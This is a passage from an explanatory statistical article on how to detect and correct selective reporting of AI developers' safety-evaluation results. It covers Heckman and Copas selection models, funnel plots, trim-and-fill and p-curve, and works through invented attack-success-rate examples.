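|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31.0% | 1.2 | 21.2% |
| 30% (correct) | 30.0% | 0.25 | 30.0% |
| 40% | 26.2% | 0.65 | 23.8% |

Estimating ω makes the error worse. With the step at 40%, the model groups the scarce results between 30% and 40% with the plentiful ones below 30%, so it estimates only mild selection and removes less than a fifth of the bias. With the step at 20%, it estimates that the developer slightly favours high results, so it corrects in the wrong direction. More data would not help, since these are already large-sample values. Viechtbauer lists a 1992 variant by Dear and Begg that estimates the cut-offs from the data, but this adds unknowns to a model that already needs many results.

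If the spread is unknown, the analyst may use the wrong value for it. Hiding high results also narrows the spread of the published ones, to 13.9 points in this example. Putting 13.9 into the equation, with ω = 0.25 and the step at 30%, gives an estimate of 28.7% instead of 30%. Assuming that all the evaluations measure the same true rate means using a spread of 5 points, which gives 23.0%, almost no correction. Overestimating the spread at 20 points gives 32.5%.

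The full likelihood estimates the spread along with θ and ω, so we don't have to guess it. In the example, this raises the standard error of the corrected mean from about 3.7 to 4.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the uncorrected mean. The correction also depends more on the assumed normal shape, because we now have to use the same 50 results to tell whether high scores are missing or the true rates vary less. *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses* included only meta-analyses with at least 30 estimates, on the grounds that telling heterogeneity from publication bias takes a substantial sample.

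### Fixing ω when results are few

Many meta-analyses have fewer than ten studies, too few to estimate ω. In 2005 Vevea and Woods proposed a sensitivity analysis instead: choose a range of plausible weights in advance and re-estimate the mean under each. If the mean changes little under severe selection, the conclusion is safe whatever the true ω. The backwards calculation above works the same way, except that it also holds the spread fixed.

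Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses*, object that this approach still requires a shape for the true effects. They also argue that it treats the chosen weights as though they were data, so it can correct too much when the assumed selection is more severe than the real one. Their alternative resembles the way pollsters reweight a survey. If unfavourable results are a quarter as likely to be published, each one that does appear stands for four, so it counts four times as much. In the invented example, the 40 low results average 17.4% and the 10 high ones 42.6%, which gives

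(40 × 17.4 + 4 × 10 × 42.6) / (40 + 4 × 10) = 30.0%

The same calculation, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, gives 25.8% for ω = 0.5 and 35.4% for ω = 0.1, close to the normal model's 26.2% and 34.6%. As ω approaches zero, the unfavourable results get nearly all the weight and the estimate approaches their average, 42.6%. The analyst can therefore calculate this worst case without special software by averaging only the unfavourable results. The method assumes that publication depends only on which side of the line a result falls. If the developer also hides a result of 70% more often than one of 35%, even the worst-case figure could be too low.

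Mathur and VanderWeele applied the worst-case analysis to 75 studies of violent video games and aggressive behaviour. The average correlation was 0.17, which some critics had attributed to publication bias. The 27 studies without a significant positive result still averaged 0.08, so even severe selection for significant positive results could not explain the whole association. In an example from Mathur's 2024 paper, 50 estimates for a class of cancer drugs had an average hazard ratio of 0.82, meaning that the disease progressed or killed patients at a lower rate on the drugs. But the 28 estimates that did not significantly favour the drugs averaged 1.03, or no benefit. The drugs may still work, but the evidence for them is open to doubt if selection was severe enough.

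Mathur and VanderWeele fitted Vevea and Hedges's model to 58 large meta-analyses to judge which values of ω are plausible. Favourable results were on average 1.17 times as likely to be published as unfavourable ones (ω = 0.85), and the estimated 95th percentile of the true ratios was 3.5 (ω = 0.28). Andrews and Kasy found a much larger ratio, more than thirty, in economics experiments. Much of the gap probably comes from which results each team counted. Andrews and Kasy used one headline finding per paper, whereas the meta-analyses also included results that papers mentioned only in passing or that the analysts had requested from researchers. Mathur and VanderWeele found preliminary evidence that including these results reduced the bias. A risk estimate built on a system card's headline scores should therefore assume a lower ω than one built on all its tables, though neither study measured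 how AI developers behave.

### Results that depend on one another

The likelihood multiplies the contributions of the results as if they were independent. Results from the same study usually aren't, nor are results from the same system card, which all concern one model. In *Estimation and inference for step-function selection models in meta-analysis with dependent effects*, Pustejovsky, Citkowicz and Joshi (2025) fit the model as if the results were independent and then correct the measure of uncertainty. One version repeatedly samples whole studies at random with replacement, refits the model to each sample, and uses the variation among the fits to build a confidence interval. In their simulations, the estimates of the mean had little bias and the intervals were acceptable. When selection was mild, though, the ordinary average could be the better choice, because the noise added by the correction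 outweighed the bias it removed. An analyst would need many system cards to use this method, because it resamples whole studies and each card counts as one study, however long it is.

Citkowicz, Pustejovsky and Joshi (2026) replace the steps with a smooth curve in *Estimating beta-function selection models in meta-analysis with dependent effects*. Their model performed better than the standard alternatives in simulations with selection. *Meta-Analytic Selection Models for Dependent Effect Sizes* (2026), part of the metaselection documentation, describes free software for both the step and smooth-curve versions.

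These models can also give different weights to different kinds of study. Pustejovsky (2025), in *Investigating selective reporting in meta-analyses of dependent effect sizes*, applied this to experiments on whether the colour red makes people look more attractive. In eleven of the studies, the researchers had preregistered their plans, committing to them publicly in advance. Pustejovsky assumed that selection had not affected these studies, gave them a weight of 1 and estimated the relative publication probability for the rest. The estimate was 0.37, with an equally large standard error, and the average effect fell from 0.21 to 0.10. For AI models, evaluations that a third party had promised to publish whatever the outcome could be given a weight of 1, like the preregistered studies.

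This only works if both groups of studies measure the same average effect. When Pustejovsky let the averages differ, the corrected effect was −0.09 in the preregistered studies and 0.26 in the others, and most of the gap counted as a real difference instead of selection. An analyst who compares a developer's own results with third-party ones would also have to choose whether to let the averages differ, because outsiders often test with different attacks and settings.

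## How do Copas and Heckman models correct for selection?

A weight-function model assumes that the chance of publication depends on the result itself, whereas an older approach from economics assumes that it depends on an unobserved factor correlated with the result, such as a developer's private expectation of how a test will go. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) applied this older approach to women's labour supply. Researchers see wages only for women who have jobs, so if women who could earn only low wages tend to stay out of paid work, the data overstate what the average woman could earn.

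When a developer skips an evaluation because it expects a bad score, the missing result is like the missing wage of someone who doesn't work. Heckman's model covers these skipped evaluations as well as results that someone obtained and then withheld, while weight-function models cover only the withheld results.

### Heckman's two equations

The analyst writes one equation for the score and another for whether it appears:

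score = xβ + e

the developer publishes the score if wγ + u > 0

Here x represents known characteristics that affect the score, such as the type of attack, and w represents those that affect publication, with coefficients β and γ. The errors e and u represent everything the analyst cannot see. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, their standard deviations are σ and 1, and their correlation is ρ. If a developer tends to withhold high attack success rates, ρ is negative.

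The bias follows in a few steps:

1. Write c for wγ. A score appears when u is greater than −c, which happens with probability Φ(c).
2. Since e and u are normal with correlation ρ, e equals ρσu plus a remainder unrelated to u. The remainder averages zero among published scores as well, so only ρσu matters.
3. The average of u, among the cases where it is greater than −c, is φ(c)/Φ(c). Statisticians call this the inverse Mills ratio, λ(c).

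The average published score is therefore

xβ + ρσλ(c)

and the second term is the bias. Take a true mean of 30%, σ = 15.8 points and ρ = −0.5. If the developer publishes 90% of its scores, λ is 0.195 and the published mean is 1.5 points too low. At 50%, λ is 0.80 and the published mean falls to 23.7%. At 10%, λ is 1.75 and it falls to 16.1%. In the invented example from the first section, the developer published 50 of 80 results and the bias was 7.6 points. Heckman's formula gives the same bias for that share when ρ is about −0.79.

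To estimate the bias, the analyst first fits the publication equation to all the evaluations, published or not, and calculates λ for each one. The analyst then regresses the published scores on x and λ, and the coefficient of λ estimates ρσ. This method requires a list of the unpublished evaluations and their characteristics, though not their scores. For system cards, an analyst could list well-known benchmarks and mark which ones each card reports.

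### Copas's version for meta-analysis

Meta-analysts seldom have such a list. The statistician John Copas replaced it with the assumption that more precise studies are more likely to appear. Copas (1999), in *What works?*, reanalysed studies of treatments meant to stop offenders from reoffending, using a model in which the chance of publication depends on the square root of the sample size. The standard version, which he wrote with J. Q. Shi, is *Meta-analysis, funnel plots and sensitivity analysis* (2000). It uses the standard error σᵢ, and study i appears if

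a + b/σᵢ + δᵢ > 0

The number a sets the overall chance of publication, b sets how much the chance rises with precision, and δᵢ is the unobserved factor, which has correlation ρ with the study's error. The same steps as before give an average published result of

θ + ρσᵢλ(a + b/σᵢ)

Large studies are published almost regardless of δ, but small ones only when δ is high. When ρ is not zero, the results of the small published studies are therefore biased in one direction.

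Very different values of a, b and ρ can fit the same published results. Suppose that published evaluations with a standard error of 2.5 points average 28%, and those with a standard error of 5 points average 26%. These averages could arise if the developer publishes 40% of its evaluations whatever their precision, with ρ = −0.83. The averages are then 2 and 4 points too low, and the true mean is 30%. They could also arise if it publishes 99% of the more precise evaluations and half of the others, with ρ = −0.51. The more precise evaluations are then almost unbiased, and the true mean is 28%. Only finer details of the results, such as how skewed they are, could distinguish the two cases.

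Weak selection makes the problem worse. Duan, Piao and colleagues (2020), in *Testing for publication bias in meta-analysis under Copas selection model*, point out that a and b disappear from the model when there is no bias. If ρ is zero, publication does not depend on the results, so the results carry no information about publication. The abstract of *Meta-analysis, funnel plots and sensitivity analysis* states that correction is "not possible without making untestable assumptions" and proposes a sensitivity analysis.

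### Reading the sensitivity plot

The analyst fixes a and b at many pairs of values, estimates θ, τ and ρ for each pair, and looks at how θ changes. *copas* (Carpenter, Rücker and Schwarzer, 2009) describes free software that does this for 400 pairs and draws four panels. One plots each study's result against its standard error, and another maps the estimate of θ across the pairs. The other two measure the degree of selection by the chance of publishing the least precise study. One plots θ against this chance, and the other plots a p-value for whether small studies still lean to one side after the correction.

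Their example combines nine trials that gave phenobarbital to pregnant women to prevent brain haemorrhage in premature babies. An odds ratio below 1 favours the drug. The ordinary random-effects estimate was 0.49, and the software gave these corrected figures:

| Chance of publishing the least precise trial | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value for remaining lean | Estimated unpublished trials |
|---|---|---|---|
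| 1.00 | 0.50 (0.32 to 0.76) | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0.82 | 0.55 (0.35 to 0.86) | 0.007 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 0.61 (0.39 to 0.93) | 0.012 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 0.67 (0.46 to 0.98) | 0.021 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 0.74 (0.54 to 1.02) | 0.046 | 6 |
| 0.37 | 0.83 (0.61 to 1.15) | 0.246 | 9 |

The reader goes down the table until the p-value rises above 0.1, where the assumed selection is strong enough to explain why the small trials lean to one side. Here that happens only in the last row, where the interval includes 1 and the evidence for a benefit is gone. The two largest trials, which were also of higher quality, found no benefit either. But small trials can lean for other reasons, such as poorer methods, and the p-value cannot distinguish these from selection.

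The worst case also depends on the choice of grid. The software's default grid stopped just short of the last row, so Carpenter and colleagues had to extend it. The default grid lets the chance of publishing the least precise study fall to about 0.3, while the grid in *Copas’ method is sensitive to different mechanisms of publication bias* (2020) lets it fall to 0.01. The default grid can therefore give a much milder worst case.

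If every evaluation in a system card has about the same standard error, the funnel plot has no asymmetry to explain. The p-value would then be high in every row, and the plot would provide no basis for choosing one correction over another.

### Selection on luck or on true differences

The correction depends on whether δ is correlated with a result's true deviation or with its sampling error. Carpenter and colleagues introduce the model with a single combined error, but their formula for the chance of publication multiplies ρ by σᵢ/√(τ² + σᵢ²), which is right only if δ is correlated with sampling error alone. *Copas selection models for meta-analysis* (2024) states that assumption and reports that Copas and Shi's 2000 and 2001 papers use the same formula for the average published result. The heterogeneity τ does not appear in that formula's bias term.

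Taken literally, this means that publication depends on how far chance pushed a study's result above or below its own true value, which no editor or developer can see. *Copas selection models for meta-analysis* calls the assumption perplexing and suggests that selection more plausibly depends on things people can observe, such as the result or its p-value.

The assumption is a serious problem for AI evaluations because true rates vary much more than sampling error does. In the invented example, the standard error was 5 points, τ was 15 and the developer published 62.5% of its results. The largest bias the Copas model allows in that case, with ρ = −1, is 5 × 0.61 = 3.0 points, but the actual bias was 7.6. To get 7.6 points from the model, an analyst would have to assume that the developer published only 16% of its results, and so ran about 310 evaluations instead of 80.

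More attempts would make the mismatch worse. With 10,000 attempts per evaluation, the standard error is below half a percentage point, so the Copas model implies almost no bias. But a developer that wants to hide a 40% attack success rate has the same reason to hide it after 10,000 attempts as after 84.

A recent variant fits evaluations better. *Copas‐Heckman‐Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare‐Event Meta‐Analysis* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) correlates δ with each study's true value. The bias then becomes ρτλ, and in the invented example ρ = −0.83 is enough to produce the full 7.6 points. The paper also lets the chance of publication depend on the number of subjects instead of the standard error, which suits attack success rates because their standard error changes with the rate itself.

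Zhou and colleagues tested their method on simulated proportions with a true rate of about 12%. In the setting with the most heterogeneity and the smallest studies, about 36 of 50 studies were published. Converted from the log-odds scale, the new method's estimate averaged 12.3% and Copas and Shi's averaged 14.5%. The confidence intervals contained the true value in 92.5% of runs for the new method and 35.9% for the older one, which is also less accurate because it treats small counts as normally distributed. The test conditions favoured the new method, because Zhou and colleagues generated the data from their own model and gave each method the correct publication probabilities. When they made publication depend on p-values instead, every method failed.

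In *Akaike Memorial Lecture 2020*, Copas (2022) admits that ρ has no clear interpretation and that the fitting algorithm sometimes fails. His newer model also makes publication depend on something observable, the result divided by its standard error. Applied to 29 trials of supervision for juvenile offenders, it lowered the average effect from 0.228 to 0.163. The model currently assumes that every trial measures the same true effect, so it would not suit a system card either.

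### What an exclusion restriction adds

An analyst who does have a list of unpublished evaluations can return to Heckman's original model. But if the same characteristics affect both the score and its publication, λ is just a function of variables already in the score equation, and that function is nearly linear. As the chance of publication rises from 20% to 80%, λ falls from 1.40 to 0.35 and stays within 0.08 of a straight line. It is therefore hard to tell from the regression whether a characteristic changes the scores or only changes which scores appear.

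Copas gives the example of a hospital testing a new form of kidney dialysis. Patients who entered late in the trial spent fewer days in hospital than those who entered early, although all had the same treatment. Hospital stays may really have become shorter, or the only change may have been in how doctors chose patients for the treatment. Copas fitted a model for each explanation, and the two models' predictions were almost indistinguishable. Only information about how the doctors chose patients could show which explanation was right.

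Econometricians therefore recommend an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects whether a result appears but not what the result is. Suppose a new rule raises the share of results that developers publish from 50% to 95%, so that λ falls from 0.80 to 0.11. If the published mean rises from 23.7% to 29.1% and the AI models have not changed, the whole rise comes from reduced selection. Dividing the 5.4-point rise by the change in λ, −0.69, gives a ρσ of about −7.8 points. Adding 0.80 × 7.8 points to the earlier mean corrects it to about 30%.

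### Howe's experiments

In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026), an independent researcher, measured how much the exclusion restriction matters when a neural network makes the predictions. He generated 2,000 data points per run and hid about half of them, with a correlation of up to 0.9 between the noise in a point's outcome and its chance of being seen. He then checked how often 90% prediction intervals contained the true outcome in regions with little data.

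At a correlation of 0.9, an uncorrected group of networks achieved 64.4%. Reweighting the visible points by their exact chance of selection, given their known characteristics, lowered this to 43.1%, because the visible outcomes were skewed even among points with identical characteristics. The two-step Heckman correction achieved 88.9% when the data included an exclusion restriction. Without one, it achieved 40.3%, and uncorrected networks did worse, at 28.8%.

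Coverage can also be misleading. Without the exclusion restriction, a version of the correction that fits both equations at once achieved 84.7% coverage because its intervals were very wide. Its predictions were off by 0.58 on average, more than the typical size of the noise (0.5), and it estimated the correlation at 0.14 instead of 0.9.

These simulations satisfy the assumptions of Heckman's model exactly, so 88.9% is close to a best case. Howe also hid half the rows of two real data sets, on house prices and wine quality, by a rule that he controlled. Of the methods without access to the hidden rows, the two-step correction gave the best-calibrated intervals in the scarce regions. No method reached 90% coverage there.

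Howe then tried the model on Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark scores from machine-learning papers until it closed in 2025. Authors choose which benchmarks to report, much as developers do, and Howe had no exclusion restriction. Eight of 13 fits gave a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, the limits of its range, which is a common sign that the data cannot determine the correlation. The others differed in sign, with 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe calls the exercise "a methodological caution, not an estimate".

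### Candidates for system cards

Howe suggests page limits and data set release dates as exclusion restrictions for benchmark scores. Disclosure rules are another possibility. A valid restriction must affect the chance of publication and have no other connection with the score. Data can confirm the first property, but the second requires a judgement about how developers work.

Page limits could help with conference papers, where authors have to cut results to fit, but system cards have no such limit. Card length would be a poor substitute because developers choose it and probably write more about models that are more capable or more dangerous, which would make length related to the scores themselves.

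Benchmark release dates affect publication because a developer can't report a test that doesn't exist yet. But when the date makes publication impossible, there are no scores from before the release to compare with later ones. The length of time a benchmark had been available when the model launched would be more useful, since a developer is more likely to have run a test that came out six months earlier than one that came out a week earlier. The extra months can also change the score, however, because benchmark questions can leak into training data and the developer has longer to tune the model. Newer benchmarks also tend to be harder, because their makers want tests that current models fail. Comparing models on the same benchmark removes the difference in difficulty but not the effects of leakage or tuning.

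Disclosure rules look like the best of these candidates. A rule that requires developers to publish certain results can push the chance of publication close to 1, and its starting date is unlikely to depend on how one model scored. But developers may respond to the rule by changing their models. If, in the example above, they also add safeguards that lower the true rate from 30% to 27%, the published mean rises only to 26.1%. The analyst would then estimate the earlier true rate at 26.5%, correcting less than half of the bias. Comparing developers that the rule covers with those it does not would help if the two groups were otherwise changing in similar ways. There are few large developers, however, and if one rule takes effect for all of them on the same day, the analyst has only one change to learn from.

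A rule could also be too narrow if it covers only evaluations that a developer has run, because the developer can then avoid publishing a bad score by not running the test. The Heckman model can handle skipped tests, but only if the analyst knows which ones the developer could have run.

A random draw would provide the cleanest exclusion restriction, and Howe mentions randomness in how people collect data as a natural source of one. For system cards, an auditor could randomly draw evaluations from a fixed list and require the developer to run and publish them. The draw would affect which results are published but be unrelated to the scores. It would also make most of the modelling unnecessary, because the average of the drawn results would be an unbiased estimate of the average for the whole list.

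## What do funnel plots, trim-and-fill and p-curve show?

Few meta-analysts can get a random sample of all studies or a list of the unpublished ones, so most look for signs of selection in the published results alone. *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias* sampled meta-analyses from three leading medical journals and found that nearly all of those that checked for publication bias used funnel plot methods. P-curve, a newer tool from psychology, examines the distribution of significant p-values. Both need only the published results and their standard errors or p-values, so they are tempting to use on system cards.

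### What a funnel plot shows

A funnel plot has one dot for each study. The horizontal axis gives the result and the vertical axis gives the standard error, reversed so that the most precise studies are at the top. If all studies measure the same true value and none is missing, the dots form an upside-down funnel, with small studies scattered widely at the bottom and large ones clustered at the top. About 95% of the dots then fall within 1.96 standard errors of the average. Selection on significance removes dots from one bottom corner, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance.

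A funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than selective publication. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) lists poor methods in small studies, real differences between small and large studies, chance, and a mathematical link between a result and its standard error. Real differences could easily arise between small and large AI evaluations. Suppose experts attack a model by hand 50 times and succeed in 40% of attempts, while a script attacks it 5,000 times and succeeds in 5%. The smaller, less precise evaluation has the higher success rate because experts are better attackers, even if the developer published everything.

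Sterne and colleagues describe a medical case in which a clearly lopsided funnel plot probably had more than one cause. Small trials of magnesium after a heart attack found that it saved lives, but a very large trial, ISIS-4, found no benefit, and neither did a later trial, MAGIC. An average that assumed one true effect gave ISIS-4 90% of the weight and showed no benefit, while a random-effects average, which weights trials more equally, still favoured magnesium. Selection on significance could not fully explain the asymmetry, since many of the favourable small trials were not significant. Flawed methods or changes in standard care may have produced the rest.

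A funnel plot loses its funnel shape when heterogeneity is large. When true rates vary by 15 points, as in the invented example used earlier, halving the standard error barely narrows the total spread. The dots form a column almost as wide at the top as at the bottom, and a developer who hides high scores removes dots at every height.

### From Egger's test to PET-PEESE

Matthias Egger and colleagues proposed a test for asymmetry in 1997, because people judge funnel plots badly by eye. The analyst fits a straight line

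yᵢ = b₀ + b₁σᵢ

to the results yᵢ and their standard errors σᵢ, and weights each result by 1/σᵢ². Dividing the equation by σᵢ gives Egger's original form, yᵢ/σᵢ = b₁ + b₀(1/σᵢ), so the intercept in his version is the slope in the funnel plot. If b₁ is far from zero, small studies lean to one side.

*Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, the paper that introduced the test, compared eight meta-analyses with later or larger single trials of the same treatments. Four disagreed with the trial, and the test flagged three of those four and none of the others. It also flagged 38% of a sample of meta-analyses from journals. But the test often misses real asymmetry when there are few studies, and Sterne and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than ten. It can also raise false alarms, which Copas and Lozada, in *Asymptotic Approximations for the Radial Plot in Meta Analysis*,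 trace to the standard errors, because these are estimates and can be correlated with the results.

The same line can supply a correction, because its value at a standard error of zero, b₀, is the predicted result of an infinitely precise study. Meta-analysts call this estimate PET (precision-effect test). PET is exactly right when the true effect is zero and only significant positive results appear, because the average published result is then 2.34 standard errors above zero at every level of precision. When the true effect is larger, the bias follows a curve instead of a straight line. For a true effect of 0.4, the bias is about 0.005 at a standard error of 0.1 and 0.15 at 0.2. Stanley and Doucouliagos (2014), in *Meta-regression approximations to reduce publication selection bias*, therefore replaced σᵢ with σᵢ² and called the result PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error).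 PEESE had the smallest bias in most of their simulations. The combined method, PET-PEESE, uses PEESE when the effect is statistically distinguishable from zero and PET otherwise.

Suppose that in the invented example half the evaluations have a standard error of 2.5 points and half have one of 5, and the developer hides three quarters of the results above the true mean of 30%. If the evaluations differ only by sampling error, the published means of the two groups are 28.8% and 27.6%, and the line through them reaches 30.0% at a standard error of zero. If the true rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the published means are 22.7% and 22.4%, and the line reaches only 23.0%. PEESE gives 22.8%. Both methods estimate the mean rate the developer would publish if every evaluation had unlimited attempts, and this developer would still hide most of the high rates.

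### Why funnels mislead for success rates

Most safety results are proportions, and the standard error of a proportion depends on the proportion itself. Suppose a developer runs three evaluations with 200 attempts each and publishes all of them. Meta-analysts often convert proportions to log odds before combining them. If r of n attempts succeed, the log odds are ln(r/(n − r)), with a standard error of √(1/r + 1/(n − r)), the formula in *The Incidence of Contrast-Induced Nephropathy and the Need of Dialysis*, a review of kidney damage after X-ray imaging of blood vessels. The three results look like this on the two scales:

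| Attack success rate | Standard error (points) | Log odds | Standard error of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | −2.94 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 2.8 | −1.39 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 0 | 0.14 |

When the attack success rates are expressed as percentages, the high rates are the least precise. In PET, this counts as a sign that the developer hid low rates, and the estimated true rate is −25%. On the log-odds scale the low rates are the least precise, so the same published results suggest hidden high rates, and the PET estimate is 89%. PEESE gives −5% on the percentage scale and 58% on the log-odds scale. The plain average of the three rates is 25%, which needed no correction.

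Even the ordinary weighted average has this problem. The 5% result gets more than five times the weight of the 50% result, although both come from 200 attempts, and the weighted average is 13.7%. Random-effects weights are more equal, which reduces the distortion.

For *In meta-analyses of proportion studies, funnel plots were found to be an inaccurate method* (2014), Hunter, Saratzis and colleagues simulated studies with very low or very high proportions. Plots of the log odds against precision were lopsided even though no studies were left out. When they put the number of subjects on the vertical axis instead, the asymmetry disappeared. They found the same contrast between the two plots in published death rates after surgery on the abdominal aorta, where the conventional plot could look lopsided without evidence of publication bias.

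Hunter and colleagues' solution requires studies of different sizes. Scores for several models on the same 200-item test all have n = 200, so their dots form a horizontal line, and Sterne and colleagues advise against any asymmetry test when standard errors are similar. Combining tests of different sizes would spread the dots out vertically, but a test's size is often related to its content. A test made up of hard tasks that take an expert a day to grade will have fewer items than a set of short questions, and models will probably score differently on it because of its difficulty alone.

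*Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews* gives another reason to avoid funnel plots and Egger's test with proportions. Both methods assume that positive results are more likely to be published, but reviewers have no agreed definition of a positive proportion. This objection is weaker for attack success rates, because a low rate usually makes a developer look better, and stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer may prefer either a high or a low score.

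Reviewers still use these methods on proportions despite warnings. *Magnitude of standard precautions practices among healthcare workers in health facilities*, a review of infection control in poorer countries, cites three cautionary sources and then applies the funnel plot, Egger's test and trim-and-fill. Many points on its plot fell outside the funnel, which heterogeneity alone can cause, but the reviewers concluded from the tests that studies were missing.

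### Trim-and-fill, step by step

Duval and Tweedie (2000) proposed trim-and-fill as a way to estimate how many studies are missing from one side of a funnel and what the average would be with them. It assumes that the complete funnel is symmetric and that the missing studies are the most extreme ones on one side. If an analyst suspects that high attack success rates are missing, the steps are:

1. Calculate the weighted average of the published results.
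2. Rank all n results by their distance from the average, with rank 1 for the closest, and add up the ranks of the results below it. Call the sum T. In a symmetric set, T is about n(n + 1)/4.
3. Estimate the number of missing results as (4T − n(n + 1))/(2n − 1), rounded to a whole number.
4. Remove that many of the lowest results and recalculate the average. Then rank the full set around the new average and repeat until the estimated number stops changing.
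5. Put the removed results back, add a mirror image of each on the other side of the final average, and calculate the average of the enlarged set.

In an invented set of eight evaluations, three have a standard error of 2.5 points and results of 27%, 29% and 31%. The other five have a standard error of 5 points and results of 8%, 13%, 19%, 25% and 36%. Each of the more precise results counts four times as much as each of the others.

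| Round | Results removed | Average | Rank sum below the average (T) | Estimated missing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 26.4% | 22 | 1.07, rounded to 1 |
| 2 | 8% | 27.6% | 25 | 1.87, rounded to 2 |
| 3 | 8% and 13% | 28.5% | 27 | 2.40, rounded to 2 |

The estimated number of missing results settles at two. The analyst fills these in with the mirror images of 8% and 13% around 28.5%, which are about 49% and 44%. The average of all ten results is then 28.5%, two points above the starting figure. If the analyst treats the two additions as real data, the standard error of the average falls from 1.21 to 1.15 points, although nobody measured anything new.

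Attack success rates often violate the symmetry assumption. Against a well-defended model, most attacks may fail almost every time while a few work well. Suppose a developer makes 200 attempts in each of eight evaluations and publishes every result: 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 6%, 9%, 18% and 45%. With weights based on each result's standard error, the average is 3.8%, and the high rates look like an excess on one side. Trim-and-fill then estimates that four low results are missing, adds them as success rates of −2%, −5%, −14% and −41%, and lowers the average to 2.0%.

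An analyst who weights all eight results equally and looks for missing high rates gets the opposite correction, because trim-and-fill adds two results of about 27% and 28% and raises the average from 11.1% to 14.3%. No results are missing in either case, so the direction of the error depends only on the analyst's choice of weights.

### How p-curve works

Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons proposed p-curve in 2014 to test whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of significant findings. They reasoned that publication distorts nonsignificant results in unknown ways, so p-curve discards every result with a p-value above 0.05 and examines the distribution of the remaining p-values. It does not need studies of different precision.

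By definition, when there is no real effect, a p-value below 0.01 turns up 1% of the time, one below 0.02 2% of the time, and so on, so equal ranges of p-values are equally likely. Among the significant ones, a fifth fall below 0.01 and a fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. Withholding all the nonsignificant results does not change these proportions.

A real effect makes small p-values more common. If studies have 50% power, meaning that half of them reach significance, about 54% of their significant p-values fall below 0.01 and only 7.5% fall between 0.04 and 0.05. Researchers can also try analyses until one is just significant, a practice called p-hacking, which tends to produce a cluster of p-values just below 0.05.

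The current version of the test divides each p-value by 0.05, so that the rescaled values are uniform between 0 and 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It converts each value to the corresponding point on a normal curve, adds up the points and divides by the square root of the number of studies. A strongly negative result counts as "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting cannot be the sole explanation for the set. A second test checks whether the curve is flatter than studies with 33% power would produce. A "half" p-curve uses only p-values below 0.025, to guard against p-hacking that pushes results well below 0.05.

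A method related to p-curve estimates effect sizes from significant results and makes the same assumption as Hedges's 1984 model.

### The critique of 2025 and the reply

*On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) shows that a single result with a p-value close to 0.05 can cancel strong evidence from all the others. In its example, three studies have test statistics (results divided by their standard errors) of 4, 3.4 and 1.964. The p-curve test converts these to scores of about −3.0, −2.2 and +2.3. The combined p-value is 0.048, so the set has "evidential value". If the third study's researchers had rounded 1.964 to 1.96, its score would be +3.8, the combined p-value would rise to 0.198, and the set would fail the test.

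The half p-curve includes only p-values below 0.025, so strengthening one result can make the whole set fall short of the standard for evidential value. This can happen when the result's p-value drops just below 0.025 and enters the test as a borderline value. Morey and Davis-Stober found cases in which steadily strengthening two results changed the verdict five times. The test is also "inadmissible" in the technical sense that some other test is at least as good at detecting effects in every situation and better in some.

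Their objection to how people interpret the test matters more for risk estimates. The null hypothesis is that every study has an effect of zero, so rejecting it shows only that at least one study has a real effect. Morey and Davis-Stober reviewed 186 papers that cited the 2015 version and found a significant result for evidential value in 84.4% of the p-curve analyses. Some researchers took such a result as proof that the whole literature was of good quality. If an analyst ran p-curve on evaluations in which a model's attack success rate was significantly below a framework threshold, a significant result would mean that at least one of the true rates was below the threshold, but the risk depends more on whether any of them is above it.

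Morey and Davis-Stober recommend against using the p-curve tests in their current form. They would keep only the original 2014 test, with a narrower interpretation, and only after further study.

Uri Simonsohn, one of the developers of p-curve, replied in September 2025 in *P-curve works in practice*. He accepted that p-curve can have the properties that the critics describe, but argued that they rarely matter. When he simulated sets of about ten significant studies and lowered every p-value by 0.001, the combined evidence became weaker in only 0.2% to 2.8% of the simulations. Adding a result with a p-value of 0.04988 reduced the power of p-curve by between 0.1% and 5%. He also pointed out that the p-curve software shows how the result changes when the analyst drops the most extreme p-values, which the critique had not mentioned.

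Simonsohn defended his method of combining p-values, which the critics call inadmissible, because it favors several moderately strong results over a single extreme one. Five p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.03 with his method and 0.097 with the 2014 method. One p-value of 0.000001 and four of 0.045 combine to 0.68 with his method and 0.012 with the 2014 method. He considers the lower sensitivity to extreme p-values a benefit because they may come from error or fraud.

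Critics and defenders of p-curve come closest to agreement on a case that resembles AI evaluations. P-curve also estimates the average power of a set of studies. Morey and Davis-Stober built an example with varied effects in which the true average power was 66% but the estimate approached 87%, and adding studies did not correct it. Simonsohn replied that p-curve handles ordinary variation well and that the bias comes from outliers with power above about 99%. AI evaluations would have many such outliers. With 200 attempts per model, the difference between success rates of 50% and 20% is 6.6 standard errors, so a test of that difference would almost always reach significance. The bias has also appeared in real data. P-curve predicted that 91% of the replications in a large psychology project would succeed, but only 36% did, according to Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve*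 (2026), a post that promotes a rival method by the same author.

In a blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) agrees with the critique's statistical points but still finds the p-curve useful as a picture, because it lets readers compare the observed p-values with what complete reporting would produce. He would not trust the formal tests or the estimates, and he finds demonstrations of bias more convincing than attempts to correct it. To correct for bias, he would go back to the original, unselected data.

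### Which AI results have a null hypothesis and a filter

P-curve requires a null hypothesis that could be true and a publication filter that favours significant results. Most numbers in system cards meet neither condition. The null hypothesis that no attack ever succeeds is useless, because a single success disproves it. And a developer doesn't need a significant p-value to publish a refusal rate of 89%.

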